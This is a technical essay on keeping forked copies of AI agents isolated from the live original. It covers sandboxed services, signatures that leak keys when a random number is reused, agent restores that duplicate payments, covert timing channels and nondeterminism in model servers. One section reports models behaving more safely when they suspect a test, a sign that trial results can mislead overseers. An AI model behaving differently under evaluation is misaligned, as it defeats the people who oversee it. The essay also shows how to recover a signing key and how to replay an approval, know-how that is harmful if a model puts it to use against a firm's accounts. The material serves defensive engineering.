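A service that can be forked avoids the dilemma. The provider would duplicate w and run the copy's requests on the duplicate with its ordinary software. The copy would then receive the same refusal that the live bank would have given, and the live balance would stay at 1,000 euros. The firm already does this with its own ledger. The conflict therefore arises only with services that nobody has made forkable, which is a practical limitation rather than a general law.

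A fork of the bank would still not include supplier R. In the trial, R receives no money, so it ships no goods and never calls to say that the amount is wrong. The bank's own replies would be exact, but anything that depends on people or companies outside the fork would still be a guess. The live account would also change after the fork as customers paid in. The provider could copy those payments to the duplicate without breaking one-way isolation, because nothing would flow back from the duplicate.

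### When the copy suspects a test

Even if a sandbox perfectly imitates an outside service's replies, the copy's behaviour may not match the original's, because an agent may behave differently if it suspects a test. *SayDo* (2026) tested language models on hazardous tasks, both in chat and in control of a simulated robot. One model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, behaved unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others.

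These figures show only a correlation. An obviously dangerous task may both look like a test and be easier to refuse. If suspicion did cause the difference, the model would behave unsafely 24% of the time in a trial where it always suspected a test and 39% of the time in live work where it never did, so the trial would make the agent look much safer than it is. *SayDo* found no systematic influence of suspicion on outcomes, and describes a case in which a model suspected a simulation, considered refusing, and carried out the dangerous instruction anyway.

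Experiments that try to isolate the cause have produced conflicting results. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that stated suspicion had little effect on the behaviour of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Aranguri and Bloom found that stated suspicion made one such model, Kimi K2.5, refuse more often. The size of the effect probably depends on the model and the task, so an engineer can't correct a trial's results by a fixed amount.

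Copies of a working agent have an advantage over purpose-built tests because they look more like ordinary use. Williams and colleagues asked a model to sort transcripts into tests and ordinary use. It classified at least 98.9% of the runs from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. It classified simulations that continued real conversations as tests at a rate within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real conversations. A forked accounts agent also starts from a real record, so it has little reason to suspect a trial at first. The replies it receives may then reveal the trial, for example if every payment is "queued" or the account number belongs to a test service.

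More realistic replies may not help if the task itself is suspicious. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that models may reasonably suspect a test when they face a high-stakes task they are unlikely to get in real use. A request to pay a routine invoice would give the accounts agent little reason for suspicion, but a request to transfer the firm's whole balance might make it suspect a test.

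Good behaviour in a trial is therefore weaker evidence than it appears. However, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) advises evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously even when a model believes it is in a simulation, because some models express the same belief in real use.

The copy's suspicion matters less when the engineer is testing a fixed change rather than predicting the agent's choices. If the copy writes a script that splits the ledger's tax column, and the engineer commits that exact script, the script will do the same thing to the same data regardless of what the copy believed when writing it.

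## Permissions, keys and random numbers held twice

Some items in an agent's memory are safe only while no duplicate exists. A manager's approval may cover a single payment, and a program that signs payment orders must never sign two orders with the same random number. Forking the agent duplicates both the approval and the random number. The duplicates do no harm while everything the copy produces stays in its sandbox, because nobody outside can use the approval twice or compare the two signatures. If even one message gets out, the duplicates can harm the original, so the third condition forbids reusing permissions and secrets.

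### Random numbers that repeat

A computer usually produces random numbers with a generator, a program that computes each number from a hidden state and then updates that state by a fixed rule. The initial state comes from events that are hard to predict, such as the timing of mouse movements. If an engineer copies the state into a second generator, both produce the same "random" numbers in the same order until one of them takes in new input.

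In *When Good Randomness Goes Bad*, Ristenpart and Yilek (2010) found this fault in widely used software. They saved a virtual machine with a web browser open, restored it and visited a secure website, then restored it again and visited another. For each secure connection, the browser picks a secret number from which both sides derive their encryption keys. Firefox sent the same secret number to both sites in all three trials, on Windows and on Linux, unless someone had first moved the mouse enough to refresh the random number generator. The owner of one site could therefore have decrypted any traffic to the other that they intercepted.

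As a safeguard, the Apache web server mixed the time and its process number into the random number generator before answering each request. This helps only if those values differ from one run to the next, and a restored server often had the same process number as before. It could also have the same time, because the restore set its clock back and it sometimes answered requests before correcting the clock. The researchers restored one saved server five times and compared each of the ten pairs of runs. With the VirtualBox software, all ten pairs reused a random number for signing. With VMware, between zero and six pairs did, depending on the settings.

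The operating system had the same fault. *Not-So-Random Numbers in Virtualized Linux and the Whirlwind RNG* (2014) reports cases in which Linux's own random number generator produced identical bits each time it resumed from the same snapshot.

### How two signatures reveal a key

A digital signature lets a bank check that a payment order really came from the firm. In DSA, the signature method in the Apache tests, the firm has a secret key d. To sign a message, its program reduces the message to a number z, draws a random number k, and computes a number r from k and some public values. The signature consists of r and

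s = (z + r·d) / k

where s now stands for part of a signature. All the arithmetic is modulo a prime, so only the remainder after division by that prime counts. Dividing by k means multiplying by its inverse, the number whose product with k leaves a remainder of 1. Real systems use enormous primes, but 23 is large enough to show the problem.

Suppose the firm's key is d = 7 and the next random number at the fork is k = 5, which gives r = 10. The original signs a message with z = 3, and the copy signs a different one with z = 12. Since 5 × 14 = 70 leaves a remainder of 1, dividing by 5 is the same as multiplying by 14.

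| | z + r·d | Remainder | Multiplied by 14 | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, z = 3 | 73 | 4 | 56 | 10 |
| Copy, z = 12 | 82 | 13 | 182 | 21 |

An outsider who has both signatures can see that r is the same in each, a strong sign that k is too. Multiplying the formula by k gives s·k = z + r·d for each signature. When the outsider subtracts one equation from the other, the term with the secret key disappears:

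k = (3 − 12) / (10 − 21) = 9/11

The inverse of 11 is 21, and 9 × 21 = 189 leaves 5, so k = 5. Either signature now gives the key. From the original's,

d = (s·k − z) / r = (10 × 5 − 3) / 10 = 47/10

Dividing 47 by 23 leaves a remainder of 1, and the inverse of 10 modulo 23 is 7, so the private key d is 7. The outsider can use it to sign any payment order in the firm's name.

One signature is safe because it gives one equation with two unknowns, k and d. A second signature with a new k adds one equation and one unknown. A second signature that reuses k gives a second equation with the same two unknowns.

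The copy can therefore sign a thousand messages inside its sandbox without weakening the key. But if one of those signatures gets out, and the original has used or later uses the same k for a different message, anyone who sees both signatures can compute d. Even a harmless test order sent to a test account could expose the key this way, if the firm signs test orders with its ordinary key. The original might notice nothing for weeks, until money leaves its account. Condition B fails at that point, because the balance now depends on what an outsider learned from the copy.

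### Renewing randomness at the fork

The obvious remedy is for the copy to take in new random material before it does anything else. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (Brooker, Graf and colleagues, 2021) addresses this for AWS Lambda, a service that runs customers' programs in small virtual machines. Loading and preparing a program can take up to a minute, while restoring a machine with the program ready can take 4 milliseconds. But all the machines restored from one snapshot start with their random number generators in the same state.

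In tests, renewing a random number generator took only 11 microseconds with random material from the Linux kernel and 0.6 microseconds with material from the processor. It is harder for a program to detect that it is running in a clone. In one method, the program marks a page of memory, and the system fills that page with zeros when it forks the process or suspends the machine. The program checks the page before it produces each random number and renews its generator if it finds zeros.

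The other method is a *generation ID*, a number that the virtual machine software changes when it starts a machine from a snapshot. According to the UAPI Group's specification, *UAPI.14 VMGenID*, cloning a running machine gives it a new ID, while pausing it or moving it to another host does not.

Linux began using the generation ID to reseed its own random number generator, but Chalios (2022), in *#snapsafe*, noted that every other generator and identifier in a clone was still the same. A FOSDEM talk, *#snapsafety* (2024), warned that programs in two clones could still produce identical "random" streams. Its slides, *#SNAPSAFETY* (2024), also call the Linux mechanism "slightly racy" because a clone can run briefly before its kernel detects the new ID.

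Tools that fork agents may not trigger any of these signals. DeltaBox, for example, makes its branches inside one virtual machine, so branching shouldn't change the machine's generation ID. Wiping marked memory works when a tool uses Linux's ordinary fork operation and the program has marked its random number generator's state. Developers of tools that rebuild processes some other way may have to add the wiping themselves.

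Even a perfect signal can't change a number the program has already drawn. Suppose the signing program draws k = 5 and the engineer then forks the agent. Both programs will sign with 5, even if they renew their generators first. Brooker and colleagues conclude that something outside the program has to keep it from opening connections, changing storage or having any other effect until the renewal is complete. Lambda can do this because its machines act only while handling a request. For a forked agent, the check on its exits could block them all until the copy has renewed its generators and discarded any numbers it had stored.

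Ristenpart and Yilek proposed a second defence, which they call hedging. The program computes k from the random number, the message and the key, using a standard scrambling function, instead of using the random number directly as k. The messages with z = 3 and z = 12 then get different values of k even if the random number repeats. The bank doesn't have to change anything, but signing with a 1,024-bit key took about 8% longer. Hedging does little when a program is generating a new key, because the program has almost nothing else to mix with the random number. A copy and an original that both create a key just after the fork could still create the same one.

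### Names and keys that need replacing

Programs also use random numbers to name database entries or requests to other services. A payment service may ask for a unique reference with each payment, so that it pays only once if a request is repeated. If the copy and the original draw the same reference for payments to different suppliers, and the copy's request arrives first, the service may treat the original's request as a repeat and leave its supplier unpaid.

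Renewing the random number generator doesn't change names that a program chose before the fork. Brooker and colleagues note that many methods for getting a group of computers to agree assume that each member has its own name. A clone that keeps the old name resembles one member taking part twice, so the engineer has to give the copy a new name as well as new random material.

Brooker and colleagues' wiping method can also keep secrets out of a copy. A program marks the memory that holds a payment key, the system wipes that memory before saving the machine, and the program requests the key from a key service when it starts again. The key service could then give the original its usual key and the copy a different one or none. AWS's current guide, *Working with snapshots*, warns that a snapshot includes the memory of running processes, so any key a program leaves in memory goes into every machine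 started from that snapshot.

This works for secrets that a program stores in a known place. But if the accounts agent has read a password in an email, the password is in its conversation record, and any copy with that record has it too. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) counts permissions and credentials as part of an agent's lasting state, along with its memories. Its survey of 435 works found that researchers had concentrated more on storing and retrieving such state than on controlling or recovering it.

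### The same request in new words

A restored agent can cause the opposite problem by choosing a new reference for a payment it has already made. In the main example in *ACRFence*, a user asks an agent to transfer 500 dollars to Bob. The agent makes up a reference, and the bank transfers the money. The agent then contacts a service that Bob controls, and the service's faulty reply crashes the agent. The framework restores the agent to the moment before the transfer, and the agent tries again with a different reference. The bank has no record of that reference, so it pays Bob another 500 dollars.

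The bank's check for duplicates relies on a program repeating its request exactly. An ordinary program that saves the reference before sending it can be expected to do so. But a restored agent writes the request again from the beginning, and the model may produce different wording or a different reference. Setting the model to always pick its most likely next word doesn't prevent this, because small rounding differences in the processors can change which word ranks highest.

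The researchers tested this with Claude Code, running on the model Qwen3-32B, and a simulated bank that rejected repeated references. All ten trials with a restore led to a duplicate payment, while none of the ten without a restore did. The result shows that the restore caused the duplicates, but not how often they occur in practice, because the researchers used one model and saved the agent's state just before the payment. They also found reports of repeated actions or similar faults for all 12 agent frameworks they surveyed, none of which guaranteed that a tool call would take effect exactly once.

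A service's check for duplicates can therefore fail in two directions:

| How the two requests get their references | References | What the service does |
|---|---|---|
| A copied generator produces both | The same | May merge two different payments into one |
| The model makes up a new one each time | Different | Makes the same payment twice |

A payment retried after a restore should keep its old reference, because it is the same payment, but a new payment made by a forked copy needs its own. The harness can arrange both if it chooses the references itself and stores them where a restore can't erase them. The random number generators should get new seeds after either a restore or a fork.

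### An approval for one use

*ACRFence* describes a second problem, with single-use approvals. An employee asks an agent to delete a customer's data, and a manager approves. The agent deletes the data, which uses up the approval. The employee then restores the agent to its state just after the manager approved. The agent has the approval again, with no record of having used it, and the employee tells it to delete a different customer's data.

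Whether this works depends on the service that receives the approval. A service that checks only whether the approval is genuine will accept it a second time, as happened in both of the researchers' attempts. The second use was refused in every attempt where the service kept a list of used approvals. The employee needs no special skill. Each record looks proper on its own, so an auditor would have to compare the approvals with the deletions to notice anything wrong.

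A list of used approvals stops an approval from being used twice, but it doesn't protect the original after a fork. Suppose the accountant approves one payment, and both agents hold the approval. The list lets only the first agent to use it pay, so if the copy pays first, the service refuses the original's payment. The approval is then like the exchange-rate service's shared allowance of one call, and the copy has interfered just by using it. To protect the original, the engineer has to keep the approval out of the copy or prevent the copy from sending it anywhere.

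The researchers propose a program that sits between the agent and its tools and records every irreversible action. After a restore, a small language model compares each new request with that record. It ignores details that normally change, such as the reference and the time, and checks those that show the agent's intent, such as the amount and the recipient. If the request means the same as a recorded one, the program returns the recorded reply without sending anything ("replaying"). If the request is different, the program blocks it until someone explicitly starts a new branch ("forking"). If the request would reuse a spent approval, the program warns the agent before it tries.

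They had not built this program when they published, and they accept that the small model could misjudge a request or that an attacker could deceive it. Two real payments of the same amount to the same supplier in one week would be harder to judge. A model that ignores the reference might mistake the second for a retry, and the supplier would not receive it. Choosing between replaying and forking also doesn't isolate a copy. A new branch shows that a payment is deliberate, but the money still leaves the live account.

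### How often a restore goes wrong

Wu and colleagues used a wider range of tasks. They ran 347 tasks on each of five agent frameworks (1,735 runs in all), restored one randomly chosen checkpoint from each run, and looked for five kinds of failure.

| What goes wrong after the restore | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The checkpoint left out something that the agent needs | 67.2% |
| The checkpoint combined parts saved at different moments | 28.2% |
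| The agent relies on an outside fact that has since changed | 11.4% |
| A repeated step turns out differently | 67.7% |
| An outside effect remains, but the agent has no record of it | 2.3% |

The count includes any difference that could change the outcome of the task, so many of these failures would not be security problems in practice. The last figure is low because few of the tasks involved outside services, and it would probably be higher for an accounts agent.

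That last failure is the output commit problem again, and changing the order in which the agent acts and records doesn't solve it without help from the outside service or a lasting record of its effects. Wu and colleagues tested both orders on 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed resources, and interrupted each workflow between the two steps. Recovery went wrong in 90 workflows when the agent acted first, because it could repeat an action it had already taken, and in 93 when it recorded first, because it could skip an action that had never happened. The researchers chose the worst possible moment for the interruption, so these numbers don't measure how common the problem is.

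### A record that survives the restore

Zheng and colleagues designed a program that decides, before a fork, restore or merge happens, whether it is safe. In the school's laptop purchase, the restore erased the approval and the payment to supplier R from the agent's workspace. Rather than relying on the workspace, the program uses an authorisation record that the agent can't change and a restore doesn't affect.

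If the restored agent asks for approval again, the program finds that the request refers to the same action as the earlier one and returns the existing approval instead of creating a new one. If the agent then tries to pay supplier L, the program refuses, because the record shows that it has already authorised payment to R and the school's rules allow only one payment. The program applies this limit when it authorises a payment, so it can refuse to pay L even if the payment to R is still waiting to go out.

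The program needs four facts:

1. The structure of the task, and which results the agent must still be able to reach. At the fork between suppliers, these are a purchase from L and a purchase from R.
2. Which requests refer to the same action. A restored request to "approve purchase 42" may be the old approval or a new one, and the wording alone can't settle it.
3. Which actions the program has already authorised, and how far each branch has got.
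4. Which rules apply to a request that arrives while the fork, restore or merge is taking effect.

Zheng and colleagues prove that all four facts are necessary. For each one, they construct two situations that look identical without it but need different answers. In one pair, two branches each contain a request with the same label, and the rules allow only one such action. The program should accept if both requests refer to the same action, because it authorises that action once, and reject if they refer to two actions.

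### Accepted and rejected forks

Before the fork between suppliers, the agent has reserved the budget and received approval. The school's rules allow two ways to finish:

- reserve, approve, pay L, ship from L; or
- reserve, approve, pay R, ship from R.

The agent asks to fork into one branch for each supplier, on the understanding that only one purchase goes ahead. The program accepts because each branch has a permitted way to finish. As soon as one branch pays, the program closes the other.

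Suppose the school's rules don't allow a purchase from R to finish. The program rejects the whole fork, even though the branch for L is still fine. Quietly dropping R would change what the agent asked for, so the program instead returns a proof that no set of rules could make the requested fork safe. An edit that only removes options can also be unsafe, so the program rejects one that removes R while a purchase from R is still a required result, unless the school has signed its consent.

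### Two plans that are safe only apart

Checking each branch separately is not enough. In another of Zheng and colleagues' examples, a company releases software in one of two ways. In a normal release, the agent gets approval and then deploys. In an emergency, it deploys first and then files a report. The rules forbid the agent from getting approval after deploying or filing the report before deploying.

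The normal release and the emergency release are each safe alone, but one workflow can't safely keep both possible if they share a single deployment request. If the program allows the agent to deploy first, the normal release can finish only by getting approval afterwards, which the rules forbid. If the program blocks deployment until the agent has approval, the emergency release becomes impossible.

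The program finds this by repeated elimination. It starts with every complete order the rules permit. In each round, it keeps an order only if, at every point along it, each required result that could still follow has a remaining order that leads to it.

| Round | Orders that survive | What the program removes, and why |
|---|---|---|
| Start | approve, deploy; deploy, report | Nothing yet |
| 1 | approve, deploy | "Deploy, report", because after deploying first the normal release has no permitted way to finish |
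| 2 | None | "Approve, deploy", because the emergency release no longer has a permitted way to finish from the start |

No orders remain, so the program rejects the combined workflow. If some had remained, they would have formed the largest safe set, which contains every other safe set, and the program would have allowed exactly those orders. The conflict would probably disappear if the agent had to choose between a normal and an emergency release before deploying, because each deployment would then belong to only one plan.

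### What the proofs and tests cover

The central theorem states that the program accepts an edit exactly when some safe way to carry it out exists. It covers six forms of edit:

- a fork into alternatives or into branches that run in parallel;
- a restore that replaces the current branch or runs beside it; and
- a merge that picks one branch or joins both.

The program's answer is valid only for the record it examined. Suppose it approves a merge, but one branch uses an existing approval before the merge takes effect. This creates no new authorisation, but it moves the branch forward, so the old answer may be wrong. The program therefore checks the record again and applies the edit only if nothing has changed. Any request that arrives as the edit is applied is handled entirely under the old rules or entirely under the new ones.

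Zheng and colleagues used Lean to check the proofs for a simplified version, in which the steps towards each result have a fixed order. The Lean-checked proofs cover all six forms of edit and both outcomes of a race between a request and a change of rules. The researchers wrote paper proofs of the theorem about the four facts and of the general version, in which some steps can happen in any order. The program passed all 19 tests written for it. For accepted edits with 2 to 128 possible results, a decision took 0.11 to 53 milliseconds.

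The time the program takes can grow quickly when steps have no fixed order, because it lists every possible order. The tests covered at most six independent steps, which can happen in 720 orders. Ten could happen in more than 3.6 million.

The theorem also assumes that every request passes through the trusted program, that the rules are correct, and that someone has registered the task in advance as a finite set of possible requests. The program refuses to register a task that could repeat a tool call any number of times before finishing. A laptop purchase easily meets this requirement, but an accounts agent that answers whatever letters arrive meets it only if the firm divides the agent's work into small, fixed procedures, such as paying one invoice.

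A fork that is safe in this sense can still violate noninterference. Suppose the accounts agent forks into two parallel branches that both request payment of invoice 42. The program authorises the payment once and gives both branches the same stored result, so the supplier isn't paid twice. But if one branch is a trial and makes the request first, the trial causes a real payment. In a fork between alternatives, the first branch to act shuts down the other, which is useful for choosing a supplier but would be a serious fault if one branch were the live agent.

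In Zheng and colleagues' model, two agents can be independent provided that they share no actions, rules or authorisation records. The firm could set up the copy this way by giving it a test account, its own signing key and approvals valid only for that account. The copy's payments would then not use up any of the original's approvals, and a signature that leaked from the sandbox would reveal nothing about the original's key.

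## Influence through shared hardware and model servers

A copy with its own files, test account and signing key may still run on the same processor as the original and send its prompts to the same model server. The fourth condition requires that nothing the copy does to this shared hardware or server affects the original. Researchers have studied such influence for half a century, but mostly as a way for secrets to leak.

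### The confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs someone else's program on private data. Even if the program can read only what the customer gives it, it might still pass the data to its owner. Lampson called the task of preventing this the confinement problem, and he sorted the possible leaks into three kinds:

- *Storage channels.* The program writes something that another program can read, such as a temporary file.
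- *Legitimate channels.* The program hides data in something it is supposed to produce, such as the bill for its services.
- *Covert channels.* The program uses something that was never meant to carry information. By computing heavily at some moments and lightly at others, it can change the speed of the whole machine, which another program can measure.

Separate state closes the storage channels between a copy and its original, and checks on messages and returned results deal with the legitimate channels, but covert channels remain. Lampson proposed letting the customer decide in advance how much load the program puts on the machine. The operating system would enforce this by slowing the program down or adding pointless disk reads. Because that could use a lot of computing resources, he also suggested limiting how much information a covert channel can carry instead. Lipner revisited the problem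 in 1975 and, according to lecture notes from Purdue University, concluded that closing covert channels would slow a system unreasonably.

### From leaking a secret to changing a decision

A leak requires a receiver that measures the signal and decodes it. A change in the original's behaviour requires only a threshold.

The 30-second timeout in the earlier example is one such threshold. If a ledger query takes 28 seconds on a lightly loaded machine and 33 seconds while the copy runs a large report, the original gets an error. It may then fall back on yesterday's list of unpaid invoices and pay one a second time.

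A delay of d seconds changes the result of a query that would otherwise take t seconds exactly when

t ≤ 30 < t + d.

If the original's queries time out after 30 seconds and 2% of them normally take between 25 and 30 seconds, a constant delay of 5 seconds makes those 2% fail. A query that normally takes 4 seconds still finishes in time.

Lampson's less demanding remedy therefore protects secrets better than it protects the accounts agent. A channel that carries one bit an hour needs about six weeks to leak a 1,024-bit key, but one bit is enough to determine whether the original pays an invoice.

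### How much neighbours slow each other down

An agent's sandbox is mostly idle while the agent waits for the model, so operators save money by putting more sandboxes on a machine than it could serve if all of them were busy. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this crowding in *TideSand* by replaying recorded agent runs on crowded machines and on machines with reserved resources. They counted a tool call as faithful if crowding made it less than 10% slower than the slowest of five reserved runs. Under an existing controller that slows some sandboxes when memory runs short, only 52% to 84% of calls were faithful, depending on the model and the tasks.

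Crowding also distorted results. In one set of tasks, an agent scores higher the faster it makes a program run. Li and colleagues scored the same finished programs on crowded and reserved machines. Scores on the crowded machines were 77% higher on average, with a standard deviation of 278%, while a second reserved run differed from the first by only 1%. Because the programs were identical, the difference came from faulty measurements and not from the agent's choices. But an agent in the middle of such a task would use the same faulty measurements to choose its next step.

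Reserving resources for each sandbox prevents most of this influence but reduces how much work the machine can do. TideSand instead predicts how much processor time each tool call will need and delays the call until the machine has enough capacity. It completed 3.8 to 10 times as many calls per hour as strict reservation, with similar fidelity. To the agent, the delay looks like a slow reply from the model. This protects measurements, but a delayed call can still miss a deadline, such as a bank's cut-off time for payments.

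A shortage can also make commands fail. As *ToolSched* (2026) points out, an agent in one container normally doesn't know that agents in other containers exist. It can't tell why its command failed, so it may keep retrying and make the shortage worse.

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) compared one Claude model's results on the same command-line tasks under six resource limits. Compared with the strictest limit, having no limit reduced infrastructure failures from 5.8% to 0.5% of tasks and raised the success rate by 6 percentage points. Some of the gain came from approaches that work only with plenty of memory, such as installing a large software library. Anthropic didn't vary the load from other programs on the same hardware, so the experiment doesn't show how much a copy would reduce an original's performance.

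### Discarded work that leaves a trace

Processors also do work that they may later discard, a technique called speculative execution. When a program reaches a branch, such as "if the invoice is approved", the processor may not yet have the value that decides it. Instead of waiting, it predicts which branch the program will take, continues along it, and discards the results if the prediction was wrong. The program's own values are then the same as if the processor had waited.

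In 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre, a group of attacks that exploit data left in the cache, a small and fast memory. Instructions that the processor runs on a guess bring data into the cache, and the data stay there after the processor discards the results. Reading from the cache is faster than reading from main memory, so a program that times its own reads can infer what the discarded instructions did. *Time Protection* (Ge, Chothia and colleagues, 2018) describes this as a covert channel out of the discarded work.

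Discarding a copy of an agent can fail in the same way. The engineer deletes the copy's files, processes and databases, just as the processor throws away the guessed values. Neither step undoes changes to parts of the machine that affect only speed, such as the processor's cache. A checkpoint leaves out the cache too, even if it covers every file and every byte of the agent's memory.

On their own, such traces change how fast the original runs but not what it computes. They become more dangerous if they reveal a key. Ge and colleagues ran a decryption program on one processor core and a spying program on another. The cores shared a cache, which let the spying program see a pattern that encoded the secret key. A hostile copy that learned the original's payment key this way could pay suppliers from the live account if it also found a way to reach the payment service.

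### Time protection

Operating systems already keep programs out of each other's memory. Ge and colleagues argue that they should also keep programs from affecting each other's timing, which they call time protection. The system divides the parts of the machine that two programs use at the same time, and resets the parts that they use in turn. In their version of seL4, the kernel does five things:

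- It divides the large caches. Each page of memory can occupy only certain parts of a cache, so the kernel gives the two programs pages that use different parts.
- It empties the small caches inside a core, and resets the core's record of past branches, before another program's turn.
- It gives each program its own copy of the kernel, because system calls leave traces in the cache too.
- It makes every switch between programs take as long as the slowest one would. Otherwise a program could delay the next one by leaving more data to clear away.
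- It lets a device interrupt only the program that uses it.

In one test, a program set a timer that went off during another program's turn and interrupted it. When the interrupts were divided between the programs, the second program ran for its full 10 milliseconds every time.

The measures also closed most of the leaks. Without them, a program could send 395 bits per second to another program on the same core through its choice of system calls. The measures cut that rate by a factor of more than a thousand. On an Intel processor, a channel through a medium-sized cache kept about 2% of its capacity. Ge and colleagues attribute the remaining leak to the prefetcher, a circuit that loads data before a program asks for them, because the channel shrank further when they turned the prefetcher off.

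In tests of the full system, programs slowed by at most 5.5%. One ran faster because its neighbour could no longer push its data out of the cache.

Time protection doesn't divide the memory bus, the path between the processor and main memory, so a copy that moves a lot of data slows the original's queries. Ge and colleagues consider the undivided bus acceptable in a cloud service because nobody had shown a practical way to steal a neighbour's secrets through it, but the slowdown happens whether or not anyone learns a secret. Intel sells a feature that roughly limits each core's use of the bus. Ge and colleagues reject it as too imprecise to stop a covert channel, but it might be precise enough to keep a query under its timeout.

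Under time protection, two programs also cannot share memory pages, even read-only ones. Tools that fork a running agent share such pages to save time and memory. A firm that wanted time protection would have to give the copy its own full set, so forking would take more time and memory.

*Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) lists the bus and the memory controllers among what the design leaves out. It also notes that mainstream x86 and Arm processors contain some state that no instruction can reset. The published proofs about seL4 still do not cover timing.

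For most original agents, the remaining cache effects are too small to matter. Emptying a core's small caches took about 27 microseconds on the Intel processor, roughly a millionth of a 30-second timeout. However, competition for processor time, disk and memory bandwidth can add seconds of delay.

### One model server for both agents

The copy and the original can run on separate machines and still send their prompts to the same model server. To save time, the server processes many requests together in a batch. In most models, the text of one request doesn't enter the calculation for another, but the number of requests in the batch can still change the words that the original receives.

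The reason is that a computer rounds most numbers to a fixed number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on how the computer groups it. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, gives an extreme example. The sum (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, because the first addition loses the 0.1. The result is 0.1 if the computer does the subtraction first, as in 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰).

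A language model produces text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. It scores every possible next token by adding up many numbers. Suppose the accounts agent is choosing between "pay" and "hold" on a machine that keeps three digits. The score for "hold" is 101. The score for "pay" is the sum of 100 and seven copies of 0.4, which is exactly 102.8.

| How the machine adds | Steps | Score for "pay" | Higher score |
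|---|---|---|---|
| One core adds all eight in order | 100 + 0.4 = 100.4, which rounds to 100, seven times over | 100 | "hold" |
| Two cores add four numbers each | 100 from the first core, 1.6 from the second; 101.6 rounds to 102 | 102 | "pay" |

With a large batch, the server can keep every core busy while computing each sum on a single core. With a small batch, that would leave some cores idle, so the server may split each sum between several. Adding the copy's request to the batch can make the server switch methods. Thinking Machines Lab points out that the server is deterministic, since the same complete batch always gives the same output. But the original's reply depends on the rest of the batch, which the original can't see, so condition C fails.

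The laboratory sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, set to choose the highest-scoring token every time. It got 80 distinct answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 responses continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City".

The remedy is to add the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. This made all 1,000 answers identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, it raised the time for 1,000 short answers from 26 seconds to 55, or to 42 after the laboratory improved one step. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode based on this work for SGLang, a widely used server program.

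### How often a batch changes the answer

Rounding can change a token only when two scores are nearly equal. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran a small Qwen model on the same text alone and in a batch of 32. The top-scoring token changed in 62 of 32,640 steps (0.19%), and in every case the two best scores were less than 0.05 apart. Batches of 16, 32 and 64 all gave the same results, so an extra request from the copy matters only if it takes the batch past a size at which the server changes its method. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) reports another test, in which moving a prompt from a batch of one to a batch of 50 changed the chosen token for 1.0% of prompts.

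Rounding is more likely to change a longer answer. If each token had an independent 0.19% chance of changing, an answer of 500 tokens would change about 61% of the time. One changed token usually alters the rest of the answer. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) compared answers produced alone with answers produced under load. Hundreds of tokens often matched, but after the first difference the texts soon had little in common.

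A model can word its output differently and still make the same decision. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave two models 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of server load.

| Model | Problems with changed text | Problems with a changed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 790 (60%) | 33 (2.5%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 484 (37%) | 16 (1.2%) |

Changes in whether a model refuses a harmful request are rarer still. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) found 63 apparent changes in small models, but after reading the answers he judged only 17 to be genuine, which implies a rate of about 0.16%. He also varied which other requests were in the batch and found no overall effect, though his test could detect only differences of 4.7 percentage points or more.

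The accounts agent would therefore almost always treat a routine invoice the same way, but it might treat an ambiguous one differently from one run to the next. An engineer would struggle to detect the copy's influence, because agents vary so much anyway. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs of coding agents for *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* and found that a score based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. They didn't trace the variation to batches.

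The copy's influence also depends on who else uses the server. On a public service with thousands of customers, the batch changes constantly, and one more agent hardly affects the chance that the original pays an invoice. If the firm runs a server only for these two agents, the copy alone determines whether the original's request is processed alone or in a batch of two. Moving both agents to a private server can therefore give the copy more influence over the original's text.

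### The price of fixed answers

Two widely used server programs, SGLang and vLLM, have deterministic modes. In tests by Xin and colleagues, these took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as the normal modes, while their own system, Detent, took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. Detent keeps the fast methods of adding but stops the server from choosing between them by batch size. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads each batch with dummy entries to keep its size constant. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty saw no changed tokens with more precise 32-bit numbers, which took about twice the memory and computation.

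A firm has to check what a deterministic mode covers. Xin and colleagues tested SGLang's deterministic mode with the random choices fixed, so each request should have produced the same text every time. The text still changed in all 20 tests in which a neighbouring request used a different rule for choosing tokens.

Making answers reproducible can also create a new delay. Gond and colleagues measured a server that produced 931 tokens per second for 11 requests. When one request required a reproducible answer, all 11 had to use a slower method, and the total fell to about 415 tokens per second. A copy that asks for reproducible answers could therefore more than halve the original's speed. LLM-42 avoids this by generating every answer with the faster method, then rechecking only those that must be reproducible. If it finds a difference, it goes back to the last matching token.

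Even with a perfect deterministic mode, a busy server takes longer to reply. The original gets the same text later, and may stop waiting before it arrives.

### Experts with limited room

Some models let one request affect another more directly. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains several smaller networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Some designs limit how many tokens from a batch an expert may process. Suppose an expert has room for two tokens, and the copy's request fills both places first. If the original's next token should go to the same expert, that token has to skip the expert or go to a less suitable one. The copy's request can therefore affect the original through its content as well as its size.

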